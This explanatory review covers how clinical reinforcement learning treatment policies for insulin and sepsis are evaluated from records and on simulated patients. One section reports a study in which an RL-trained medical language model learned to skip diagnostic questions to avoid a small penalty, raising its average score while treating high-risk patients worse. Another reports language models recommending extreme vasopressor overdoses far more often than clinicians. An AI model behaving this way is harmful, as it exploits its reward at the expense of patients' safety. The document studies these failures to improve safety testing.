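# Testing clinical reinforcement learning policies on simulated patients before deployment

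## Treatment policies and why they are tested on simulated patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of earlier decisions how to make a series of decisions that leads to a good outcome. Medical researchers use it to produce treatment policies, which are rules that use the available information about a patient to choose a treatment at each decision. A policy might set the rate of an insulin infusion, or choose doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for a patient with sepsis, a condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. Each dose changes the patient's condition before the next dose is chosen, and the outcome may only become clear days later.

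Developers cannot safely test an unproven policy on patients. Instead, they can use hospital records to estimate how patients would have fared under it, or run it on simulated patients, using a program that computes how a patient's condition changes after each treatment. Most published work relies on records, but these contain little about treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and a new policy is of interest mainly where it differs from what clinicians do.

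### A policy that sets insulin doses

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained policies to control an insulin infusion in type 1 diabetes. Their set-up has all the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

The state is the patient's condition at a given moment. The policy observes only part of it: the current blood glucose, the current infusion rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten since the last observation. It does not observe the patient's sensitivity to insulin or how fast the stomach empties, although both also affect what happens next. The action is the new infusion rate, from 0 to 0.5 units a minute. Each step lasts ten minutes, and a full course lasts 48 hours, or 288 steps.

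The reward is a number that scores the result of each step. Frost and colleagues calculated it from blood glucose with an established risk index, so that it is positive between roughly 70 and 180 mg/dL and negative outside that range. Under their formula, a step at 112 mg/dL scores about 51 points, a step at 50 mg/dL about −10, and a step at 300 mg/dL about −17. A course ends early, with a penalty of 10,000 points, if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. The value of a policy is its average total reward over a course, though many studies count later rewards slightly less than early ones. Training searches for a policy with a high value. A high total does not rule out a dangerous low, because one step at 112 mg/dL outweighs five steps at 50 mg/dL under this formula.

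Programs can learn games and robotics tasks by trial and error, but learning to treat patients this way could harm them. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded treatment histories without trying new actions on anyone. Each entry in such a dataset holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the way treatment was actually chosen in the records, usually by clinicians. Offline algorithms tend to overrate actions that are rare under the behaviour policy, because the data contain few bad results to correct the estimate. Many therefore keep the learned policy close to recorded practice.

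### Estimating the value of a policy from records

Off-policy evaluation uses recorded data to estimate how well a policy would do if it chose the treatment in place of the behaviour policy. Researchers mostly use two approaches, or combinations of them.

Importance weighting takes the outcomes that real patients had and counts some patients more heavily than others. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as

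$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients and $R_n$ is the total reward in the record of patient $n$. For each decision, the fraction is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would give the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy $b$ would give it. The weight $w_n$ is the product of these fractions over the whole course, so patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done count for more. With enough data, the estimate is correct on average if clinicians at least sometimes took every action that the new policy would take, and if $b$, which is itself an estimate for human clinicians, is right.

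The difficulty comes from multiplying across decisions. Many policies are deterministic, so they recommend exactly one action in each state, and a single disagreement with the clinician sets the patient's weight to zero. Suppose such a policy has a 70% chance of agreeing with clinicians at each of 20 independent decisions. The chance of agreement at all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so about 8 of 10,000 recorded treatment courses match in full. Each of those 8 patients has a weight of about 1,250, and the other 9,992 have a weight of zero. One more death among the 8 would raise the estimated mortality by more than 12 percentage points.

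About 280 courses would match if there were 10 decisions, and fewer than one in a million would match if there were 40. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon". Twenty decisions is realistic. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues examined, clinicians' decisions were grouped into four-hour blocks, with up to 20 blocks per patient, and the reward (survival or death) came only at the end. A course that matched the policy for 15 blocks and then diverged therefore had no separate outcome for those 15.

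Statisticians have developed several refinements, most of which reduce variance but add some bias. Gottesman and colleagues tried four methods on a cohort of 19,275 patients. Possible values ran from −100 to +100, but estimates from the two unweighted methods varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. They then used a weighted method to compare a learned policy, the clinicians' own practice, random treatment and no treatment. The median estimates were close together, and most of the spreads were wide. If an evaluation can barely distinguish random treatment from clinical practice, it provides only weak evidence that a new policy is better than either.

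Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of fractions. It trains a function $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total reward from now on if the patient in state $s$ receives action $a$ and the policy decides everything afterwards. For a deterministic policy, training adjusts $Q$ to make the following error small, on average, over all recorded steps:

$$\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

The prediction for one step should equal the reward $r$ received in that step plus the prediction for the next state $s'$, with $\gamma$ setting how much later rewards count. Averaging the final predictions over patients' starting states estimates the policy's value. These estimates vary much less because they use every recorded step, including steps from treatment courses in which the clinician later departed from the policy.

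The Q-function's predictions can still be wrong. The term $Q(s',\pi(s'))$ is the predicted result of the policy's own choice in the next state. If no clinician made that choice for a similar patient, the function has to extrapolate, and there is no recorded outcome to correct the prediction. Any error then passes back into the predictions for earlier steps.

Neither approach therefore has much data where clinicians rarely or never took the policy's preferred action. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the statistical term "positivity violation" for the extreme case, in which a strategy requires an action that clinicians never took in that situation. In a clinically important example of sparse data, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat those patients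 aggressively, and many die anyway. Because there were almost no records of very sick patients left untreated, the algorithm assigned a higher value to minimal treatment than to aggressive treatment, which had known poor results.

Off-policy evaluation may even favour a policy that never treats critical patients. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) describe this example in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*. Most of the patients who died did receive treatment, so their treatment doesn't match the policy and their records get weights near zero. Their deaths therefore barely affect the calculation, and the policy receives a very high score. Nanayakkara and colleagues decided not to use statistical off-policy evaluation in their work.

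### The 2024 sepsis case study and later work

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave the most extensive demonstration of these problems in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*. ("Dynamic treatment regime" is the older statistical term for a treatment policy.) They ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, comparing four reinforcement learning algorithms, a supervised model that imitates clinicians, and five naive rules, one of which picks doses at random. They evaluated each policy using nine metrics and three definitions of the reward, on 13 patient groups, one of which was the full test set.

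The ranking depended on how the reward was defined. One algorithm won most often when the reward came from NEWS2, a bedside score of how ill a patient is, and another did when the reward was survival. The imitation model won more often than any of the reinforcement learning policies when the reward was based on organ failure.

On one common metric with the NEWS2 reward, where higher is better, random dosing scored −3.84 and the clinicians' recorded treatment scored −4.39. Random dosing also beat three of the four learned policies, and another naive rule scored highest of all. Luo and colleagues treat a result like this as a failed sanity check on the metric. That seems right, because an unreliable estimate is far more plausible than random doses outperforming intensive-care doctors. The case study does not show that reinforcement learning is useless for sepsis, since in some patient groups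 a learned policy beat the imitation model on nearly every measure. The study was also limited to one dataset and to algorithms and metrics current in 2024.

Later work has added safeguards, but matching records are still scarce. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of the field, found that evaluation was still largely inconsistent from study to study. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, required candidate policies to reach a minimum effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. A low value shows that an estimate from a large cohort is only as precise as one from a handful of patients. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective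 sample size of 1.9 from 500 held-out patients for a sepsis policy built on a language model, even though they capped extreme ratios in 47% of the steps. They note that this figure describes the importance weights, not the amount of data behind a fitted Q-evaluation.

A stroke study suggests that fitted Q-evaluation needs checks of its own. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated policies for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent clots, on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Importance weighting was unusable because it left an effective sample size of 0.21% (about 94 patients), even though each course of treatment had only two decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a small advantage over physicians of 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). The reward depended largely on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity.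 When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome predicted by patients' initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. An apparently strong result can therefore depend heavily on how the reward is defined. The study is a single-author preprint on one registry, and the correction is a diagnostic check that cannot prove the treatment effect is zero.

Evaluation from patient records is still the norm. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses it for intensive-care treatment on the grounds that direct interaction with patients is infeasible. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three included a prospective trial in humans: one on type 2 diabetes, one on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and one on incontinence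 after prostate surgery. Two used a simulated environment, both for insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes. The other 45, including every study of a sepsis policy, relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

### What a simulator adds

A simulator is a program that computes a patient's next state after any treatment the policy chooses, even one no clinician has ever given. For example, if an insulin policy doubles the infusion at 3 a.m. in response to a falling glucose reading, there may be no matching case in patient records, but the simulator will compute what follows. A simulated patient is one setting of the simulator's parameters and starting state, treated as an individual. Developers can restart the same simulated patient and try a different dose from the same moment, which is impossible with a real patient.

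Developers can also run a policy in the simulator and count what happens, rather than infer the result from someone else's decisions. They can then use these results to test evaluation methods. Frost and colleagues ran their insulin policies on simulated patients held back from training and compared the results with the forecasts of fitted Q-evaluation. The forecasts were reasonably accurate for policies trained on data with the original decision times, but 1.5 to 3 times too high when the data had been averaged into blocks of several hours. Without the simulator, the inflated forecasts would have made those policies seem better than they were.

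"True" here means true of the simulated patients. How well the result applies to real patients depends on the simulator, which can be anything from a set of physiological equations to a model learned from the same kind of records as the policy.

Simulated testing is therefore one source of evidence among several. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges these sources in six rungs, where the higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them.

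| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the learning problem reflect the clinical decision? | Review by stakeholders; reasons for the chosen states, actions and rewards |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks on coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates with their uncertainty; simple baselines |
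| Stress testing | Does performance hold up under plausible change? | Subgroups, sensitivity analyses, shifted conditions, worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in actual care? | Silent trials, randomisation, controlled rollout |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Monitoring, response to drift, repeated audits |

Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third rung. The fourth is stress testing, which means running the policy under conditions deliberately harder than, or different from, those it was trained on. Simulated patients suit this well because the tester controls the conditions. Zhao also mentions simulation under the fifth rung, as an early step before silent trials, in which the policy runs alongside real care without influencing it. The ladder is a proposal from a narrative review by one author, and there is no evidence yet that policies tested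 in this order turn out safer. It is still useful to require, as Zhao does, that stress-test reports state the range of conditions in which the policy remains acceptable, as well as the setting in which it scored best.

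## Deciding what counts as a failure

A policy's value is an average, so it can be high even if the policy seriously harms a few patients. A safety test instead counts failures. A failure is a simulated course of treatment that breaks a safety condition the developers wrote down before the test, such as "glucose never falls below 54 mg/dL".

Defining failure before running the simulations matters because a developer who has already seen the results can usually find a definition that the policy passes. If glucose fell to 52 mg/dL in several simulated patients, lowering the limit to 50 would turn those failures into passes.

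### How a better average can hide worse care

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on three synthetic tasks: reviewing a medication refill, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots). The model starts each case with incomplete information. It can ask a rule-based simulator about one finding at a time, and it ends the case by choosing an action, such as emergency treatment. The reward is

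$$R=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n$$

Here $U(\mu,a)$ is the score the researchers assigned to action $a$ for a patient whose hidden condition is $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. An action that scores 0.90 therefore yields 0.81 after three questions. Murphy and Saenz tested the model on 60 new cases per task and reported results for high-risk patients separately.

| Task | Stage | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
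|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Pain | After | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Refill | Before reinforcement learning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refill | After | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

In both tasks, the overall average rose while results for high-risk patients got worse. Asking fewer questions avoids a small penalty in every case, and only a few patients have a dangerous condition that the skipped questions would have revealed. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best possible strategy is to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earns 0.17.

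Only 2 of the 60 pain cases were high-risk, so the fall of 0.062 in their average lowered the overall average by about 0.002. The gains on other patients easily outweighed this.

Two cases are also far too few to measure the size of the harm. The refill test had seven high-risk cases and a single training run, and no clinical experts had validated the scores for each action. In the anticoagulant task, results for patients at high risk of clots improved, although the model asked half as many questions. A larger test had 14 high-risk patients among 200. Murphy and Saenz had deliberately removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the model's supervised training data. The resulting model averaged −0.285 on high-risk patients, but anyone looking only at its overall average of 0.337 would have missed this.

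The same study shows why testers should settle their choices in advance. Murphy and Saenz picked a stage of training by looking at the test results. One training variant scored 0.248 on high-risk pain cases at that stage, but 0.158 by the end of training. They describe the higher figure as optimistic because they used the test results to pick the stage.

### From a clinical hazard to a test condition

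A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) looks for hazards in the delivery of vasopressors. A team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers used a standard list of guidewords (omission, commission, early, late and incorrect) to consider how treatment could go wrong. They left out "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

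Jia and colleagues identified six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They then focused on sudden changes. A rapid drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a rapid rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. They found 19 possible causes, including a kinked line and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation. Five concerned the design or training of the policy.

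The next step is to turn the hazard into a condition that a program can check. A program can check a condition on actions, such as a limit on dose changes, using only the policy's recommendations. A condition on states, such as a lower limit on glucose, covers harm from any sequence of doses, including those nobody thought to prohibit, but checking it for a new policy requires a simulator.

The condition also needs a threshold. Jia and colleagues counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as sudden. Their policy chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a jump between no drug and the highest level exceeds the threshold. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it does not count as sudden, although it is hard to see why it would be much safer. Testers should check for changes that fall just below a threshold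 before they set it.

A failure rate is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Clinicians made sudden dose changes for 60 of 2,160 test patients (3%), while the learned policy recommended them for 756 (35%). Jia and colleagues then gave the policy the change in dose as an extra input and penalised large jumps in training, which reduced the number to 170 (8%). They judged that the new policy met their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". However, 170 is nearly three times 60, and the requirement did not define "close". Setting a maximum rate in advance, such as 4% of patients, would have made it clear whether the policy passed.

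Current care is the obvious comparator, but it can be a weak standard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), critical care physicians treating difficult sepsis cases on paper without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Five experts had rated every possible treatment before recruitment began. Current care is also harder to use as a comparator in a simulator, because no clinician is present and the tester has to write it down as a protocol. A simple rule, such as a fixed dose, is therefore a useful second comparator, because there is little reason to deploy a policy that fails more often than a fixed dose.

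The last step is to list the patient groups that need separate results. Sivaraman and colleagues also evaluated a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than that of the clinicians' decisions. But it was 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, and 1.43 points lower among those whose viable treatments varied widely. Both of these lower estimates are consistent with no difference from the clinicians, but the model did significantly worse in each group than it did for other patients. Grouping patients by a standard score of organ failure showed no such drop, so a tester who grouped them only by how ill they were would have missed the problem. Each group also needs enough patients for a reliable result, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than in hospital records.

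For the insulin policy described earlier, a complete definition might allow glucose to fall below 54 mg/dL during a 48-hour course in at most 1% of simulated patients, and in no more patients than under a fixed infusion rate. It would also require separate results for patients who are very sensitive to insulin and for those whose stomachs empty slowly. The 1% is only an example, and clinicians would need to choose the real figure.

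### The AI Clinician safety study

The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy first published in 2018, recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four unsafe scenarios, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often clinicians and the policy made the unsafe choice, using 984,269 decision points from a public database of intensive-care records. The study is the fullest early example of defining failures for such a policy. It is now mainly of historical interest, but later tests use similar rules.

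Two measurements define the scenarios. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
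| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55 and venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75 and venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, with more than 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

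Doctors disagree on exactly where low and high blood pressure begin, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, giving too little fluid, the difference was not significant. Across all four scenarios, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079.

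They then retrained the policy with a different reward. The original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days. The new one also subtracted 30 points for every decision in the training records that matched an unsafe scenario, a penalty they chose by trial and error. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, and its unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for clinicians. Some of the drop was to be expected, since the penalties themselves lower the score. The large advantage over clinicians is an estimate from off-policy evaluation and is subject to all the weaknesses of that method.

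Retraining removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, only about 6% of the original policy's total. Festor and colleagues tested the retrained policy on the same four scenarios that they had penalised, so the result provides little evidence about other hazards. They name several that they did not cover, such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure.

The overall rates are also easy to misread. Clinicians made an unsafe decision at only 2.2% of all decision points, but they left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time it occurred. Researchers should therefore state whether a failure rate is a percentage of all decisions, all patients, or only the situations in which the failure was possible.

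Some decisions that the rules label unsafe were probably good care. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped treating low blood pressure. Doctors may also raise blood pressure on purpose after some types of brain haemorrhage. Such cases make clinicians look less safe than they were and make the policy's advantage harder to interpret. The study did not examine whether patients did worse after decisions labelled unsafe.

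Festor and colleagues tested the treatment policy on recorded states, which is the main limitation of their test. The patient's blood pressure at each point resulted from what clinicians had done, so the policy's doses never affected it. The test could count bad responses to low blood pressure, but it could not show whether the policy would have caused it. They noted that sepsis had no high-performance simulator in which to explore safety limits without risk to patients.

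### Later uses of the same approach

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* applies the same blood-pressure limits of 55 and 95 mmHg to language models that recommend sepsis treatment. It uses its safety rules only for evaluation, not for training. On two of three off-policy estimates, all three general-purpose models it tests scored higher than clinicians. But their rates of extreme vasopressor overdosing were 1.57% to 2.58%, compared with 0.19% for clinicians. A developer choosing on estimated value alone would have preferred a model that gave extreme overdoses at least eight times as often as clinicians.

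*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch such errors by placing 38 physicians in a mock intensive-care room with a patient mannequin and showing them made-up AI recommendations. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, so real errors may be harder to spot. Even with these doses, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened, so a doctor's review does not justify accepting a high failure rate in the policy.

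The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that the researchers first tried out the cases on other critical-care doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Any developer could copy this simple check. If clinicians cannot agree on whether an event is a failure, counting such events will not show whether a policy is safe.

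### Measuring how close a course came to failure

A simple count treats a glucose of 53 mg/dL the same as a glucose of 30, and treats 55 the same as 110. The robustness score is a number that says by how much a course met a safety condition or broke it. For the condition "glucose never falls below 54 mg/dL", it is the lowest reading minus 54:

$$\rho=\min_t\,(G_t-54)$$

$G_t$ is the glucose reading at time $t$. If the readings are 110, 82, 61 and 75, the lowest is 61 and the score is +7. If the lowest reading is 49, the score is −5. A positive score means the course met the condition, a negative score means it failed, and zero means glucose reached the limit without crossing it.

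For an upper limit, the score is the limit minus the highest value. With the vasopressor limit of 0.75, a jump from 0 to 0.786 scores −0.036 and a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 scores +0.004. A count records the first as a failure and the second as a pass, but the scores show that the jumps are nearly the same size. A search program can also use the score to look for simulated patients who come progressively closer to failure, even before it has found one who fails.

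When a test has several conditions, the overall score is usually the lowest individual score, so a wide margin on one condition cannot make up for violating another. The scores first need a common scale, because differences of 5 mg/dL in glucose and 5 mmHg in blood pressure are not equally serious.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds up graded penalties for high blood pressure, high lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), low urine output and low blood oxygen. The total reflects the combined burden of these problems. The blood-pressure penalty starts at 85 mmHg and reaches one point at 95. Any pressure below 85 adds no penalty, so this measure, unlike a robustness score, cannot distinguish a patient at 84 from one at 70.

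The robustness score depends only on the worst moment, so it doesn't reflect how long a low lasts. A single reading of 49 mg/dL and six hours at 49 both score −5. If duration matters clinically, the developers need a separate condition for it, such as a limit on the total time below 70 mg/dL.

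## Choosing or building the simulated patients

Simulated patients respond to whatever treatment the policy chooses, so they can show how its doses would affect glucose or blood pressure. A synthetic dataset is a fixed set of generated patient records and, like real records, contains only the results of the treatments in it, so it cannot show the effect of any other dose the policy might choose.

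Suppose a synthetic record shows a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg at 10 a.m., no vasopressor given, and a pressure of 61 an hour later. If the policy would have given a vasopressor at 10 a.m., the record does not contain the pressure that would have followed. The tester then has to use off-policy evaluation and faces the same shortage of matching cases as with hospital records.

### A synthetic dataset: Health Gym

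*The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022) describes a free collection of synthetic datasets for developing reinforcement learning algorithms. Privacy rules make real patient records hard to share, so these datasets are meant to resemble real records without describing any real person. The first three cover 3,910 patients with acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), 2,164 with sepsis and 8,916 with HIV.

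Kuo and colleagues produced them with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into patient records. The critic scores how realistic a record looks, and its training widens the gap between its average scores for real and synthetic records. The generator's training makes the following loss as small as possible:

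$$L_G=-\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z))\big]+\lambda\sum_{i>j}\big|r^{\text{syn}}_{ij}-r^{\text{real}}_{ij}\big|$$

Here $z$ is the random input, $G(z)$ is the resulting set of records and $D$ is the critic's score. Kuo and colleagues added the second term, which compares the correlation $r_{ij}$ between each pair of variables in the synthetic data with that in the real data, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Training therefore pushes the generator toward records that the critic scores highly and that reproduce the real correlations. Neither term directly measures whether a synthetic patient responds correctly to a dose.

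The generator also produces a patient's whole course at once, including the treatments. It does not take a dose as an input, so a tester could not use it to try a different dose, even with access to the generator as well as the published files.

Kuo and colleagues first checked whether the synthetic data looked realistic. In the sepsis dataset, 43 of 44 variables passed a statistical test comparing their real and synthetic distributions. The exception was the maximum vasopressor dose, whose spread differed between the real and synthetic data. Vasopressors are one of the two treatments that a sepsis policy controls, so this failure matters more than a failure on a typical variable would.

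They then checked whether the synthetic data were useful. For each disease, they trained one policy on the real data and another on the synthetic data, using the same algorithm, and compared how often each policy chose each action. The two policies chose actions at similar rates for hypotension and sepsis but not for HIV. The policy trained on synthetic HIV data recommended one drug combination 23.73% of the time, while the policy trained on real data never did. Another combination made up 16.90% of recommendations after training on real data and 0.02% after training on synthetic data. One likely reason is that the real data contained only 50 drug combinations, whereas the generator could produce 1,152.

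Even close agreement on these frequencies is limited evidence, because two policies could each give vasopressors in 10% of decisions but to different patients. Kuo and colleagues say that the synthetic datasets should not replace the real ones. A developer can still use the synthetic datasets to write and debug training code before getting access to hospital records.

### A toy simulator

The smallest useful simulator is a single rule for a toy patient with diabetes:

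$$G_{\text{next}}=G-s\,d$$

$G$ is the patient's glucose in mg/dL, $d$ is the insulin dose in units, and $s$ is the patient's sensitivity to insulin, here 40 mg/dL per unit. The policy calculates the dose from the sensor reading $R$:

$$d=\frac{R-120}{40}$$

The policy gives no insulin if the reading is 120 or lower. If glucose is 180 and the sensor is accurate, the policy gives (180 − 120)/40 = 1.5 units, which lowers glucose by 40 × 1.5 = 60, to 120. The robustness score for the condition that glucose never falls below 54 is then 120 − 54 = +66.

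The number 40 is the patient's actual sensitivity in the simulator and the developer's estimate of that sensitivity in the policy. The glucose $G$ and the reading $R$ are also separate quantities, though they are equal when the sensor is accurate. A tester can change any of these without changing the others.

The toy patient never eats, and each dose takes full effect within one step. More realistic simulators replace the one-line rule with physiological equations, a longer set of hand-written rules, or a model fitted to patient records.

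### Physiological equations: UVA/Padova

The best-known simulator of type 1 diabetes comes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. It divides the body into linked compartments, such as the stomach, gut, liver, blood plasma and the tissue under the skin. Differential equations describe how fast glucose and insulin move between them. The equation for glucose in the plasma, $G_p$, is a running balance:

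$$\frac{dG_p}{dt}=EGP+R_a-U_{ii}-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t$$

The liver releases glucose at the rate $EGP$, and meals add it at the rate $R_a$. The brain and other tissues that do not need insulin use it at the rate $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys excrete it at the rate $E$ once its level is high. The last two terms describe exchange with glucose in other tissues, $G_t$. These tissues include muscle and fat, which take up more glucose when insulin is active.

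Separate equations describe insulin, which a pump delivers under the skin. The insulin passes gradually into the blood and acts on the liver and muscle after a further delay. To compute the next state, the program holds the policy's infusion rate constant and solves all the equations forward by a few minutes.

Simulated patients differ in parameters such as body weight, insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. The full population has 300 patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, but researchers often use a smaller set of 30. US regulators have accepted the simulator in place of animal tests for some insulin-dosing algorithms.

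The developers assumed a fixed structure for the equations. In the original version, a patient's insulin sensitivity also stayed the same all day, but later versions let it vary. The developers took the original parameter ranges from measurements in people without diabetes and then adjusted them for type 1 diabetes.

This kind of simulator is good at showing failures caused by delay. Suppose glucose is 220 mg/dL after a meal and the policy gives extra insulin. Ten minutes later the reading is still about 220, because little of the insulin has reached the blood, so the policy gives more, and it does the same at the next few readings. An hour or two later, the doses are all acting at once and glucose drops too low. The simulator can produce this result even if no clinician ever dosed a patient this way, because its equations include the delay.

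The standard equations do not include exercise or infection. Exercise can cause sudden low blood sugar in a person who has recently taken insulin, but a test on these simulated patients would find no such failures, even for a policy that would cause them in real patients.

Extreme doses need similar caution. The program will compute a glucose level after ten times the usual dose, but the result is reliable only if the equations still hold far outside the conditions in which their parameters were measured.

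### Hand-written rules: the Oberst and Sontag sepsis simulator

Oberst and Sontag published a much simpler simulator of sepsis in 2019. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a test environment and sets out its rules. The simulator has 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 8 = 1,440 possible states. Heart rate and blood pressure each have three levels, oxygen has two and glucose has five. The state also records whether the patient has diabetes and which of three treatments are running.

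At each step, the policy turns antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors on or off. The program then applies the following rules, using random numbers to decide which changes occur.

| Treatment | While on | When withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | High heart rate becomes normal (50%); high blood pressure becomes normal (50%) | Normal heart rate becomes high (10%); normal blood pressure becomes high (50%) |
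| Ventilation | Low oxygen becomes normal (70%) | Normal oxygen becomes low (10%) |
| Vasopressors, patient without diabetes | Low blood pressure becomes normal (70%); normal becomes high (70%) | Normal blood pressure becomes low (10%); high becomes normal (10%) |
| Vasopressors, patient with diabetes | Low blood pressure becomes normal (50%) or high (40%); normal becomes high (90%); glucose rises one level (50%) | Normal blood pressure becomes low (5%); high becomes normal (5%) |

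Pace and colleagues label the last treatment "vasodilators" in their table but call it a vasopressor in the text, which fits its effect on blood pressure. Vital signs unaffected by treatment can also move up or down a level by chance. The patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal.

These rules can expose a policy that ignores an important difference between patients. For example, a policy might give vasopressors for low blood pressure without checking for diabetes. After one step, a patient without diabetes has a 70% chance of normal pressure, while a patient with diabetes has a 50% chance of normal pressure and a 40% chance of high pressure. If the policy leaves the drug on once pressure is normal, the chance of high pressure at the next step is 70% without diabetes and 90% with it. The drug may also raise the glucose of the patient with diabetes, who would then have two of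 the three abnormal signs that cause death.

Because the tester knows every probability in the simulator, they can calculate a policy's true survival rate and compare it with an evaluation method's estimate. They can also hide the patient's diabetes from the policy and measure how much harm the missing information causes. Neither check is possible with real patient records.

Many of the hazards in sepsis treatment cannot occur in this simulator. A treatment is either on or off, so there are no overdoses and no sudden changes between a low and a high dose. The policy cannot give fluids. The simulator records blood pressure only as low, normal or high, so a tester cannot write a condition such as "below 55 mmHg" or distinguish a patient at 54 from one at 35. The death rule is also odd, because low blood pressure and low oxygen together never kill a patient whose heart rate and glucose stay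 normal.

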